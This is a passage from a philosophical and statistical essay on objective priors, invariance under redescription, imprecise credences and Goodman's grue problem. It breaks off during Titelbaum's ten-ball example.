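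Symmetry arguments can give a different prior for the same coin. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes imagines a population whose members have conflicting opinions about $\theta$, and requires that giving everyone the same new evidence leave the spread of opinions unchanged. The resulting prior, $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, has an infinite total. After one head, the probability of another is 2/3 under the even spread over $\theta$ and 3/4 under Jeffreys's prior. Jaynes's prior doesn't give a finite total until the coin has landed both ways, though after one head its weight lies overwhelmingly near $\theta = 1$. Jaynes thought this suited a chemist who sees one sample of a compound dissolve and concludes that every sample will.

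### Chentsov's theorem

We can think of $\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$ as the distance between a coin with bias $\theta$ and one with bias $\theta + d\theta$. More generally, if outcome $a$ has probability $p_a$ and a small change adds $u_a$ to it, the squared distance between the old distribution and the new one is

$$\sum_a \frac{u_a^2}{p_a}.$$

The mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved that, apart from a constant factor, this distance measure is the only Riemannian metric that is invariant under all sufficient statistics. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) states this result for models with finitely many possible observations. A Riemannian metric measures distance by adding up small steps, each with a squared length that is a quadratic function of the step. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity, such as the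 number of heads in a fixed number of coin tosses.

Adding irrelevant detail reverses this kind of summary, so it shouldn't change distances either. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 1/4, and whenever it lands tails we draw one of three cards at random. There are now four equally likely outcomes, but which card we draw gives no information about the coin.

This example contains most of the proof that *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) outlines in a supplementary note. When $n$ outcomes are equally likely, renaming them can't matter, so the squared length of a step must be $\alpha_n\sum u_a^2$ for some constant $\alpha_n$. Splitting each outcome into $k$ equal parts divides the sum of squares by $k$, so $\alpha_{kn} = k\alpha_n$, which means that $\alpha_n = cn$. If we raise the probability of heads by $\varepsilon$, each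 of the three tails outcomes loses $\varepsilon/3$, and the squared distance is

$$4c\left(\varepsilon^2 + 3\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2}{9}\right) = \frac{16}{3}\,c\,\varepsilon^2 .$$

The general formula gives $\varepsilon^2/(1/4) + \varepsilon^2/(3/4) = \frac{16}{3}\varepsilon^2$, which is the same up to the constant. The same argument works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to irrational ones.

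Another version concerns lost information. Recording only whether a die landed on six can't make two dice easier to tell apart, so distances should never grow when we discard or blur data. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) shows that the Fisher metric is again the only suitably continuous measure that satisfies this condition, up to a constant.

Splitting states unevenly changed the answers of maximum entropy, but it can't change these distances, because the theorem only allows splits with known proportions. The theorem explains why we should use this metric rather than another. It doesn't explain why Jeffreys's rule is invariant under reparametrization, since every Riemannian metric would give an invariant prior. It also doesn't concern credences, so someone who gives equal credence to equal distances is still applying the principle of indifference, though on a scale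 with a much better claim to be special.

### The same coin, two priors

The Fisher information averages over observations that might have occurred, so the prior depends on how the experimenter planned to collect the data. Suppose we toss the coin until it has landed heads $r$ times. This takes $r/\theta$ tosses on average, each worth $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, so

$$I(\theta) = \frac{r}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)} = \frac{r}{\theta^2(1-\theta)}, \qquad \pi(\theta) \propto \theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

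Small values of $\theta$ get more credence than before, because we would keep tossing for longer with a coin that rarely lands heads. Now suppose we get three heads in 12 tosses, the last on the twelfth toss.

| Plan | Prior | Probability of the data | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 12 times | $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ | $220\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$ | 3.5/13 ≈ 0.27 |
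| Toss until the third head | $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$ | $55\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$ | 3/12.5 = 0.24 |

The probabilities of the data under the two experiments differ only by a constant factor, so according to the likelihood principle, which many statisticians accept, both experiments should lead to the same conclusions about $\theta$. A person with a fixed prior obeys this principle because the constant cancels in Bayes's theorem. Jeffreys's rule violates it by giving the two experiments different priors. Two people who use the rule and watch the same twelve tosses can reach different conclusions just because they had different plans for when to stop, and someone who finds a record of the tosses without the plan can't apply the rule.

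The order of the data can matter too. Kass and Wasserman consider someone who does both kinds of experiment and uses the posterior from the first as the prior for the second. Suppose two tosses give one head, and tossing until the next head takes two more. If we start with the prior for a fixed number of tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is 0.5. If we process the same results in the opposite order, starting with the prior for tossing until a head, it is 0.44.

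Even if the choice of plan is itself evidence, much as Williamson argues vocabularies are, the rule seems to adjust for it in the wrong direction. A person who decides to toss until the third head presumably expects heads to turn up reasonably often, yet under this plan the rule makes rare heads more credible. The effect is small once there is plenty of data. With 300 heads in 1,200 tosses, both plans give 0.25.

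### Several unknowns

With more than one unknown, the Fisher information becomes a matrix and the prior is the square root of its determinant. For normally distributed measurements with unknown mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this gives $1/\sigma^2$. Jeffreys found that prior unacceptable because it implies that 30 observations with a given amount of scatter would leave us no less certain about a mean when we estimate ten means than when we estimate one. He treated the mean separately, which gives $1/\sigma$.

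The repair makes the prior depend on the description again. Kass and Wasserman give an example from Peter McCullagh. If measurements $x$ follow a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) with centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, then their reciprocals $1/x$ also follow a Cauchy distribution, with spread $\sigma/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. Someone who records $x$ uses the prior $1/\sigma$, while someone who records $1/x$ uses one over the spread of the reciprocals, which becomes $1/(\sigma(\mu^2+\sigma^2))$ when converted to a density over $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Jeffreys's original prior, $1/\sigma^2$, is the same for both.

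In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed another approach, reference priors, which choose the prior that leaves the most for the data to teach. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, made the idea exact. The information we expect from an experiment, given a prior $q$, is

$$\int\!\!\int p(x \mid \theta)\,q(\theta)\,\log\frac{p(\theta \mid x)}{q(\theta)}\,dx\,d\theta ,$$

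the average relative entropy between the credences after the experiment and those before it. A reference prior maximises this quantity in the limit as we repeat the whole experiment without end. The limit is essential. For a single toss, the best prior would put half its credence on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that never does, so that one toss would settle the matter.

Expected information doesn't depend on how we label $\theta$, so reference priors are also invariant under reparametrization. For a well-behaved model with one unknown parameter, the reference prior is Jeffreys's prior. Berger (2025) notes that the method also covers models for which the Fisher information doesn't exist.

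When there are several unknowns, the statistician has to say which one is of interest, and the prior depends on the answer. For normal measurements, the reference prior is $1/\sigma$ if we want to know $\mu$ or $\sigma$. If we want to know the ratio $\delta = \mu/\sigma$, it is

$$\pi(\delta, \sigma) \propto \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + \delta^2/2}},$$

whereas the prior $1/\sigma$ on $\mu$ and $\sigma$ becomes a constant when we rewrite it in terms of $\delta$ and $\sigma$. So a person who asks both questions needs two different priors about the same pair of numbers.

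This dependence has a benefit. For example, suppose we measure each of many objects twice, with the same unknown error variance throughout. As the number of objects grows, the variance estimate from Jeffreys's original rule approaches half the true value, while the estimate from the reference prior for the variance approaches the true value.

But the separate answers may be inconsistent. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) considers 1,000 categories and only three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. Jeffreys's rule works as if each category had already received half an observation, so the two categories that contain all the data get a total probability of 4/503, less than 1%. If each category is instead given its own reference prior, category 240 gets 62.5%, category 876 gets 37.5%, and each of the others gets 12.5%. These probabilities add up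 to more than 125, rather than 1. The probabilities for the colour of Keynes's book also add up to more than 1, because each colour is weighed only against its own absence.

Berger and colleagues look for one compromise prior that stays close to all the separate ones. In their example, this prior adds about a thousandth of an observation to each category and gives the two observed categories about 50% and 25%. Bernardo's chapter *Reference Analysis* instead concludes that the long search for a unique prior to represent ignorance within a model was misguided. Even after choosing the parameter of interest, we must often rank the others by importance, and *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) notes that this requires prior information or a subjective choice.

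### A model in place of a scale

Maximum entropy needs a base distribution for a continuous quantity because the obvious formula, $-\int p \log p$, changes with the description. If we spread credence evenly over a cube's side between 0 and 1 foot, the formula gives 0. If we express the same opinion in terms of volume, it gives $\ln 3 - 2 \approx -0.90$. Jaynes replaced it with

$$-\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx ,$$

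where $m$ is the base, or background measure. He derived this by starting with a finite set of points, for which entropy is well defined, and letting them become ever denser, so that $m$ describes how densely they lie. Since $p$ and $m$ change in the same way under a reparametrization, the result is invariant. But someone still has to supply $m$, which is why Kass and Wasserman call this solution "rather circular".

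Jeffreys's rule could supply $m$, but it needs a model of some observation, and van Fraassen's factory example doesn't include one. Suppose we intend to measure the next cube with an instrument whose errors have the same typical size for every cube. If the instrument responds to some function $g(s)$ of the side $s$, the Fisher information is proportional to $g'(s)^2$, so the prior is uniform over $g(s)$. The probability that the side is at most half a foot is then 1/2 for a ruler, which responds to the side, and 1/8 for a weighing scale, which responds to the volume. If the ruler's errors instead grow in proportion to the length, the prior is proportional to $1/s$, the same improper prior that scale symmetry gave.

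Everyone who uses the same model gets the same prior, so nobody has to choose between side and volume any more. But the prior now depends on the choice of model, and using a weighing scale is no reason to think that the factory makes mostly large cubes. This is a serious objection if the prior is supposed to be a reasonable opinion about the factory.

It matters less if the prior is only an agreed starting point for analysing a given kind of measurement. Jeffreys moved towards this view. In 1931 he wrote that anyone who assigned a different probability on the same data was "simply wrong", but by 1955 he was suggesting that statisticians could choose among equally good rules by international agreement, as scientists do with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman, who trace this change, think such defaults are reasonable when there is a lot of data and dangerous when there is little data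 relative to the number of unknowns.

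## Learning from counts when the categories are a choice

A statistical model supplies a prior only if someone has already listed the possible observations, and sometimes nobody can. Walley (1996), in *Inferences from Multinomial Data*, imagines a closed bag of marbles whose colours we don't know. We shake the bag, draw a marble, put it back and repeat. The first six draws are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. What is the probability that the next marble is red?

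The answer should depend mainly on the counts, which are one red marble in six draws. But the usual rules also require the number of colours the bag could contain, and we can count the possible colours in many ways.

### Sequences and compositions

Suppose for now that every marble is red or blue. Spreading credence evenly over the possible sequences of draws prevents learning, as Huemer showed in his argument about induction.

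Instead, we can spread credence evenly over compositions. A composition says how many marbles of each colour turn up but ignores their order. Two draws have three compositions: two reds, one of each colour, and two blues. If each gets 1/3, the middle one splits its share between "red then blue" and "blue then red", which get 1/6 each. After a red marble, the probability of another is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/6} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

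With $k$ colours and $N$ draws, of which $n_j$ had colour $j$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{next is colour } j) = \frac{n_j + 1}{N + k}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which he used to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. With two colours and $i$ reds in a row, it gives $(i+1)/(i+2)$, the formula Huemer got by spreading credence evenly over the possible chances.

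### Carnap's continuum

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap put Laplace's rule into a family of rules that differ only in how quickly they learn:

$$P(\text{next is colour } j) = \frac{n_j + \lambda/k}{N + \lambda}.$$

The prediction is an average of the observed frequency $n_j/N$, with weight $N$, and the even share $1/k$, with weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ we predict the observed frequency. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the prediction approaches $1/k$ whatever the counts. Laplace's rule has $\lambda = k$. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) gives the values of $\lambda$ for other standard priors, including $k/2$ for Jeffreys's prior and 1 for one that Wilfred Perks proposed in 1947.

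All of these rules except $\lambda = 0$ depend on how we divide up the colours. Here is the probability of red after one red marble in six draws:

| Categories | $k$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | Laplace ($\lambda = k$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red; any other colour | 2 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| red; blue; green | 3 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| red; blue; green; any other colour | 4 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
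| red; nine other colours | 10 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| nine shades of red; any other colour | 10 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

In the last row, we add up the probabilities of the nine shades. Under Laplace's rule, red is more likely than not, although five of the six marbles were some other colour. By splitting red or the other colours further, we can bring Laplace's answer as close to 1 or 0 as we like. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, splitting can move the answer only within a limited range, which for $\lambda = 2$ is between 1/8 and 3/8.

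### Walley's principle

Walley proposed that conclusions from observations should not depend on the categories in which we record them, and called this the representation invariance principle. De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, illustrate it with the event "the next marble is red or green". One person sorts marbles into red, green, blue and any other colour, while another sorts them into "red or green", blue, yellow and any other colour. Both use four categories, and both have seen six marbles, three of them red or green. Carnap's rule with $\lambda = 2$ nevertheless gives the event a probability of 0.5 for the first person and 0.44 for the second.

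De Cooman and colleagues also assume that the order of the draws doesn't matter and that we have no reason to treat one colour differently from another. The limits we put on the probability of a colour can then depend only on how often it has turned up and the total number of draws. Before the first draw, "red", "blue" and "red or blue" must therefore all have the same limits, and by the argument about shades of "colourful", those limits must be 0 and 1.

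De Cooman and colleagues prove that only one rule gives exact probabilities after that and still satisfies the principle. It sets the probability of each colour equal to its observed frequency, so after a single red marble we would be certain that the next will be red. This suits only someone who was sure from the start that all the marbles had the same colour but didn't know which.

Always answering "between 0 and 1" also satisfies the principle. To learn at a sensible speed, we need a further assumption, which De Cooman and colleagues call a "leap of faith".

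### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's solution is to start from many priors at once. A Dirichlet prior spreads credence over the possible shares $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ of the colours in the bag, with a density proportional to

$$\prod_j \theta_j^{\,s t_j - 1}, \qquad t_j > 0, \quad \sum_j t_j = 1 .$$

It leads to the prediction $(n_j + s t_j)/(N + s)$. In effect, we add $s$ imaginary draws to the real ones, and a fraction $t_j$ of them have colour $j$. Carnap's rule sets every $t_j$ to $1/k$. Walley fixes $s$ but keeps every possible choice of the $t_j$, so the imaginary draws may have any colours at all. The lowest prediction for colour $j$ comes from supposing that almost none of them had it, and the highest from supposing that almost all of them did:

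$$\text{lower} = \frac{n_j}{N + s}, \qquad \text{upper} = \frac{n_j + s}{N + s}.$$

The number of colours no longer appears because, as Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, merging two colours adds their shares of the imaginary draws and leaves the total at $s$. The same model therefore applies to the merged vocabulary, with fewer categories.

| Draws so far | Probability of red, $s = 1$ | Probability of red, $s = 2$ |
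|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| one, red | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 |
| one, blue | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 |
| six, one of them red | 1/7 to 2/7 | 1/8 to 3/8 |
| 600, 100 of them red | 0.166 to 0.168 | 0.166 to 0.169 |

The width of the range is $s/(N+s)$, so it falls from 1 before any draws to 1/2 after $s$ draws. With $s = 2$ and six draws, the range is the same as the one Carnap's rule with $\lambda = 2$ covers when we split the colours in every possible way. The probability that the next marble is red or green is between 3/8 and 5/8, whichever of the two lists of four categories we use.

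The model also ignores irrelevant draws, which is attractive. Suppose someone peeks at the next marble and tells us only that it isn't blue. With $s = 2$, the probability that it is red is then between 1/5 and 3/5, the same interval we would get from the three non-blue draws alone.

Halpern and Koller showed that complete invariance requires nearly every prior, which would prevent learning. Walley's model can still learn because it requires less invariance and limits the priors by fixing $s$. His principle covers merging and splitting colours, but not translations that mix one draw with another or with something outside the bag.

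### Choosing how fast to learn

Bernard says that $s$ must be large enough for the range to include the answers that other reasonable methods give, but small enough for us to learn something. He recommends 1 or 2 but considers the choice unsettled. One argument for 1 is that the limits then agree with the confidence limits of classical statistics, which don't use priors. In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin develop a different method that also makes no assumption about the number of categories.

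Carr (2019) argues that imprecise credences, which are ranges or sets of probabilities instead of single numbers, face the same charge of arbitrariness that led people to adopt them. The charge seems fair here, because nothing about an unopened bag favours $s = 1$ over $s = 2$, yet after one red marble the lower limit is 1/2 with $s = 1$ and 1/3 with $s = 2$.

Fixing $s$ also commits us to a surprisingly strong opinion about the bag. Under any prior in the model, the probability that the first two marbles fall in the same category is

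$$\frac{1 + s\sum_j t_j^2}{1 + s} > \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

With $s = 1$ this is more than 1/2, however many categories there are. If we sort the marbles by weight to the nearest microgram, we must still think that the first two probably weigh the same. Most people would accept this conclusion for "red" and "not red" and reject it for micrograms, but under Walley's principle we must treat the two vocabularies alike.

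More data doesn't always narrow the range much either. In one of Bernard's examples, 100 draws produce no red marbles, and the question is whether more than one marble in a thousand is red. With $s = 1$, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. A bag with one red marble in a thousand fits the data almost as well as a bag with none, so the answer still depends on the prior.

### When belief never moves

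The model assumes that we see each marble's colour without error. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) prove in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that if we might misread any colour as any other, however rarely, the range stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many marbles we draw.

Suppose we misread one marble in a hundred, and we record red 1,000 times in a row. The model includes priors that make it almost certain that the bag has no red marbles. If we never made mistakes, the first red marble would rule out that possibility. With errors possible, 1,000 misreadings in a row have a probability of $0.01^{1000}$, which is tiny but not zero. Some of the priors are so extreme that a bag with no red marbles is still the more probable explanation, so the lower limit stays at 0.

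Piatti and colleagues give the example of a medical test with known error rates. We would learn nothing about whether the next patient is ill, however many test results we had. But with a single prior, a tiny error rate makes only a tiny difference. They conclude that we may have to start with firmer opinions and give up some of the invariance. This seems right, since every real observation has some chance of error.

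The same thing happens in a simpler case that Eva takes from the philosopher Susanna Rinard. An urn contains either only green marbles or marbles of which a tenth are green. If our credence that they are all green is $p$, a green draw raises it to

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/10} = \frac{10p}{1 + 9p}.$$

The draw raises every value of $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. But if our credence is the whole range from 0 to 1, the range stays the same. For example, 1/1,000 is still in the range after the draw, because a value that started at about 1/10,000 has risen to it.

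If we start with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, a green draw changes it to 0.53 to 0.99. But we can't apply the starting range to every partition, as we saw with the eleven shades of "colourful", so we need a reason to use it for this question and not others.

### Ignorance without probabilities

People often find exact probabilities unreasonable. In *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, Benétreau-Dupin (2014) gives the example of an Elizabethan play. We might know roughly how long such plays are and still have no idea how probable it is that this one has exactly 16,633 words. He concludes that we need sets of probabilities. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks even these are the wrong tool.

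In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) imagines that we are waiting for a coded message about land and sea. Two code books number the 16 logically distinct messages, and each number stands for opposite messages in the two books. If code 6 means "sea" in one book, it means "not sea" in the other. If we know nothing about land or sea, learning that the sender has switched books should not change our confidence in the message coded 6, so we must have been equally confident in "sea" and "not sea".

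The same goes for every message that could be either true or false. "Sea but no land" must be as credible as its negation, "land or no sea". It entails "sea", so it can't be more credible than "sea". In turn, "not sea" entails "land or no sea" and can't be more credible than that. We therefore have a chain in which nothing can go down and the first and last members are equal:

$$\text{sea but no land} \;\le\; \text{sea} = \text{not sea} \;\le\; \text{land or no sea} = \text{sea but no land}.$$

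Norton argues that ignorance assigns the same degree of belief, $I$, to every proposition that is neither certain nor impossible. $I$ can't be a probability, because a proposition and its negation would then be equally probable, so every such proposition would have probability 1/2, and three mutually exclusive possibilities can't each have probability 1/2.

Norton also derives a contradiction without negating any propositions. Suppose all we know about a number $x$ is that it lies between 0 and 1. If we replace $x$ by $1 - x$, or by $1 - \sqrt{2x - x^2}$, we know exactly as much about the new number, and applying either replacement twice returns the original number. The first replacement swaps the numbers below 0.5 with those above it, so each half must have probability 1/2. The second swaps the numbers below 0.293 with those above it, so each of these parts must also have probability 1/2.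 The numbers between 0.293 and 0.5 must therefore have probability 0. By repeating the argument with other intervals, Norton shows that every part of the range must have probability 0.

He considers representing ignorance by the set of all probability distributions, but objects that this set changes when we swap each proposition with its negation. If red, blue and green have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their negations have 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to 2 rather than 1. This objection matters only if we care about the individual distributions, because the range of probabilities for every uncertain proposition is 0 to 1 before and after the swap.

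### Refusing to compare

Eva agrees with Norton that we should treat every partition alike, but thinks that giving everything the same degree of belief is irrational. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet, so each face has an area of up to 4 square feet. On Norton's view, we should be as confident that the area is between 1 and 2 as that it is between 1 and 4. We would then pay nothing to swap a bet that wins $1 million if the first claim is true for one that wins $1 million if the second is true, although the second bet wins whenever the first does and in many other cases.

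Eva suggests that we should have no comparative opinion about the cells of a partition if we have no evidence about them. We would decline to compare "the area is between 0 and 1" with "the area is between 1 and 2", rather than be equally confident in both. This avoids the contradiction in the cube factory because, as with White's small, medium and large squares, we can compare two things with each other even if we can't compare either with a third. We can still be more confident in the wider range of areas than in the narrower one.

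Eva adds the mild condition that if we are at least as confident in $q$ as in $p$, we must be at least as confident in "not $p$" as in "not $q$". Then there is only one state of complete ignorance, in which we are at least as confident in $q$ as in $p$ only when $p$ entails $q$. To see why, suppose we rank $q$ at least as high as $p$ although $p$ doesn't entail $q$. By the condition, "not $p$" ranks at least as high as "not $q$", which ranks at least as high as "$p$ and not $q$". But "not $p$" and "$p$ and not $q$" are cells of the same partition, so we should not have compared them.

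This state doesn't depend on the description, because a faithful translation preserves entailment. But for the same reason, it contains no opinions beyond what logic requires. Halpern and Koller's results would lead us to expect this kind of invariance.

Eva says we can still learn from this starting point. After learning $e$, we should be more confident in $q$ than in $p$ if and only if we were previously more confident in "$e$ and $q$" than in "$e$ and $p$". In Rinard's urn, Eva thinks we should initially be more confident in "the marbles are all green, and we draw a green one" than in "a tenth are green, and we draw a green one". After drawing a green marble, we should therefore be more confident that they are all green than that a tenth are.

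One can fairly object that the learning depends entirely on this initial comparison. But the same comparison can be added to a set of probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that the marbles are all green, the comparison means that $p > (1-p)/10$, so $p$ must be more than 1/11. A green draw then moves the range from between 1/11 and 1 to between 1/2 and 1. Eva is therefore mistaken in replying that adding the comparison wouldn't help because the range could still run from 0 to 1, excluding the endpoints, and would never move. The set of probabilities allows as much learning as the comparative ranking does, and both need an initial opinion that ignorance doesn't supply.

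### White's coin

Roger White, who defends the principle of indifference, objects to imprecise credences for a different reason. Suppose you have no idea whether some proposition $q$ is true, but a friend knows. On the heads side of a fair coin, the friend writes whichever of "$q$" and "not $q$" is true, writes the false one on the tails side, and hides which side is which. The coin is tossed and lands with "$q$" facing up.

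You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if $q$ is true, so your credences in heads and in $q$ must be the same. Before the toss, your credence in heads was 1/2 and your credence in $q$ was the range from 0 to 1. If your credence in $q$ doesn't change, your credence in heads must widen to that range, although you know that the coin is fair. The same would have happened if "not $q$" had landed facing up, so you could have predicted the widening before the toss. White thinks this is absurd and that your credence in $q$ should have been 1/2 all along.

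The widening can be costly. Suppose you play this game with 1,000 coins and 1,000 unrelated propositions, and someone offers you 2 to 1 on heads each time, after the coin has landed. If you accept only bets that look good on every probability in your range, you will turn them all down. But you know that about half of the coins will land heads, so accepting every bet would almost certainly make a large profit. To make that profit, you would have to commit to the bets before the tosses.

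Defenders of imprecise credences can point out that the message on the coin is relevant to how it landed. If your credence in $q$ were 0.9, seeing "$q$" should make you 90% confident of heads, and if it were 0.1, only 10% confident. When you have no idea how likely $q$ is, you also have no idea how the message should change your confidence in heads. This explains why your credence in heads widens, though it doesn't remove the drawback.

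A better reply is that White's reasoning also leads to contradictions. Let $q$ be "the marble is red". White's reasoning about the coin gives red a probability of 1/2. Suppose you know the marble is red, blue or green, and your friend uses a fair three-sided die instead. Your friend writes the true colour on side 1 and the other two on sides 2 and 3 in random order, and hides the numbers. The die lands on "red". It landed on side 1 if and only if the marble is red, and side 1 had a probability of 1/3, so by the same reasoning the probability of red should have been 1/3 all along.

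## Grue and what evidence alone can favour

Walley's marble example concerned how finely to divide the colours. Two people can also use the same number of categories but disagree about which things belong together. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman used this kind of disagreement to raise a problem for every method of predicting from observed instances.

An object is "grue" if someone examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. Under the simplest rule of induction, observed As that are B support "all As are B", so our observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the ones that nobody examines before $t$ are blue.

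Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support the prediction of further instances. He asked why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

Most people reply that "grue" mentions a time, or that it joins two unrelated conditions with "or". However, someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to explain our words in the same way:

| Word | Applies before $t$ to examined things that are | Applies to other things that are |
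|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

Whichever pair of words we start with, green and blue or grue and bleen, the definitions of the other pair mention a time and contain an "or". Norton (2004) points out that any word like "same" that we define using green and blue has a counterpart defined using grue and bleen, so it doesn't help to say that two green emeralds resemble each other in a way that two grue ones may not.

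Complicated definitions don't stop us from projecting other predicates, either. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, gives the example of "bilaterally symmetrical", whose definition in terms of a left fin and a right fin is logically complex. "At home" referred to three different addresses in turn while he was a graduate student, but it was still safe to predict that he would be at home at the end of the day. For centuries, physicists who followed Aristotle thought that lifeless objects naturally moved in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it. It took astronomy and mechanics, rather than the grammar of their predicates, to show that they were wrong.

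### One rule, three answers

Goodman's trick can also reverse a numerical prediction. Titelbaum (2011), in *Symmetry and Evidential Support*, applies it to an early method of Carnap's, which spreads credence evenly over compositions. If the first of two emeralds is green, the probability that the second is also green is 2/3, as it was for the marbles.

Now let $H$ apply to the first emerald if it is green and to the second if it is not green. Anything we can say with "green" we can also say with $H$. But "both emeralds are $H$", which means that the first is green and the second is not, now counts as a uniform composition and gets 1/3. We can also treat the pair of emeralds as a single object with two properties, "its first emerald is green" and "its emeralds match". With only one object, there is no order to ignore, so each of the four states gets 1/4.

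| Vocabulary | Both green | Only the first green | Only the second green | Neither green | Second green, given that the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $H$ | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| matching pair | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

### Facts that tell green from grue

Norton thinks the symmetry between the two vocabularies defeats Goodman's argument. If we translate only our talk about emeralds, many other facts still hold for green but not for grue, and a good account of induction can use them. For example, gems of the same type generally share a colour but not grue-like properties. If we translate all of science, no such facts are left, but then we have probably just described the same world in other words.

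Norton compares this to a story in which every length and duration doubles overnight and every mass halves. The speed of light and Planck's constant keep their values, and if we leave gravity aside, no experiment could reveal the change. An emerald that reflected light at 550 terahertz now reflects it at 275, but every instrument has changed to match. Norton thinks we should say that only the units have changed. "All emeralds are green" in one total description and "all emeralds are grue" in the other would then state the same fact, and no method of inference should favour either.

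This seems right about total translations. It is less helpful in the ordinary case, where the emerald either will or won't match the grass next year. If gems of one type always share a colour, we can deduce from one green emerald that the rest are green, with no induction at that step. If they only generally do, the emeralds still to come might be exceptions, and we need a reason to find that less credible. Norton accepts that our knowledge about gems rests on further inductions in gemology and chemistry. We can add all of this knowledge to the evidence and ask what the larger body of evidence favours, which is the subject of a theorem by Titelbaum.

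### A theorem about favouring

The notation $f(h_1, h_2, e)$ means that the evidence $e$ favours the hypothesis $h_1$ over the hypothesis $h_2$. Titelbaum assumes that favouring has a direction, so if $e$ favours $h_1$ over $h_2$, it doesn't also favour $h_2$ over $h_1$. He also assumes that favouring holds between propositions, so it doesn't depend on how they are expressed. He doesn't assume that it comes in degrees, that it obeys the laws of probability, or that any two hypotheses are comparable.

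Favouring is substantive if it sometimes goes beyond logic, that is, if $f(h_1, h_2, e)$ holds in at least one case where the three propositions are logically independent, meaning that all eight combinations of true and false are possible. Nearly everyone who believes in evidential favouring thinks it is substantive. For example, our past observations of the sun favour the hypothesis that it will rise tomorrow over the hypothesis that a giant Cadillac will rise instead, although they entail neither.

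The other condition says that favouring depends on the pattern of what we say and not on which properties we say it about. Suppose that a language is rich enough to express the three propositions and whatever else bears on them, and that $\pi$ rearranges its predicates, for instance by putting "green" wherever "grue" stood and the reverse. Favouring treats predicate permutations identically if

$$f(h_1, h_2, e) \quad\text{implies}\quad f(\pi(h_1), \pi(h_2), \pi(e)).$$

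The theorem is that no favouring relation can both be substantive and treat predicate permutations identically.

The proof uses a language in which exchanging two predicates swaps $h_1$ and $h_2$ but leaves $e$ unchanged. If $e$ favours $h_1$ over $h_2$, identical treatment implies that $e$ also favours $h_2$ over $h_1$, which contradicts the assumption that favouring is asymmetric. The hard part is showing that such a language always exists.

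### Ten balls

In one of Titelbaum's examples of substantive favouring, someone draws a ball from a well-shaken urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, and we learn that its number is between 1 and 5. This seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are between 4 and 7.

We need an exchange that turns the odd numbers into the numbers from 4 to 7. The numbers 5 and 7 belong to both groups and 2 belongs to neither, so they can stay where they are. Outside the evidence, 9 is odd but not between 4 and 7, and 6 is between 4 and 7 but not odd, so they can trade places. Within the evidence, 1 and 3 both have to trade places with 4, so we can split 4 into two states by supposing that someone also tossed a coin and counting "4 with heads" and "4 with tails" separately.

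Now choose four properties of the draw, $F$, $G$, $B_1$ and $B_2$, as follows:

| | $F$ but not $G$ | $G$ but not $F$ | both $F$ and $G$ | neither $F$ nor $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both $B_1$ and $B_2$ | 1 | 4 with heads | 2 | 8 or 10 |
| only $B_1$ | 3 | 4 with tails | 5 | 8 or 10 |
| only $B_2$ | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 or 10 |
| neither $B_1$ nor $B_2$ | 8 or 10 | 8 or 10 | 8 or 10 | 8 or 10 |

The seven cells marked "8 or 10" divide up those two numbers with the help of further coin tosses. The new vocabulary can still express everything we could say about the number, and its four properties can occur in any combination. In this vocabulary,

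- "between 1 and 5" means $B_1$, together with $F$ or $G$;
- "odd" means $F$, together with $B_1$ or $B_2$, but not all four;
- "between 4 and 7" means $G$, together with $B_1$ or $B_2$, but not all four.

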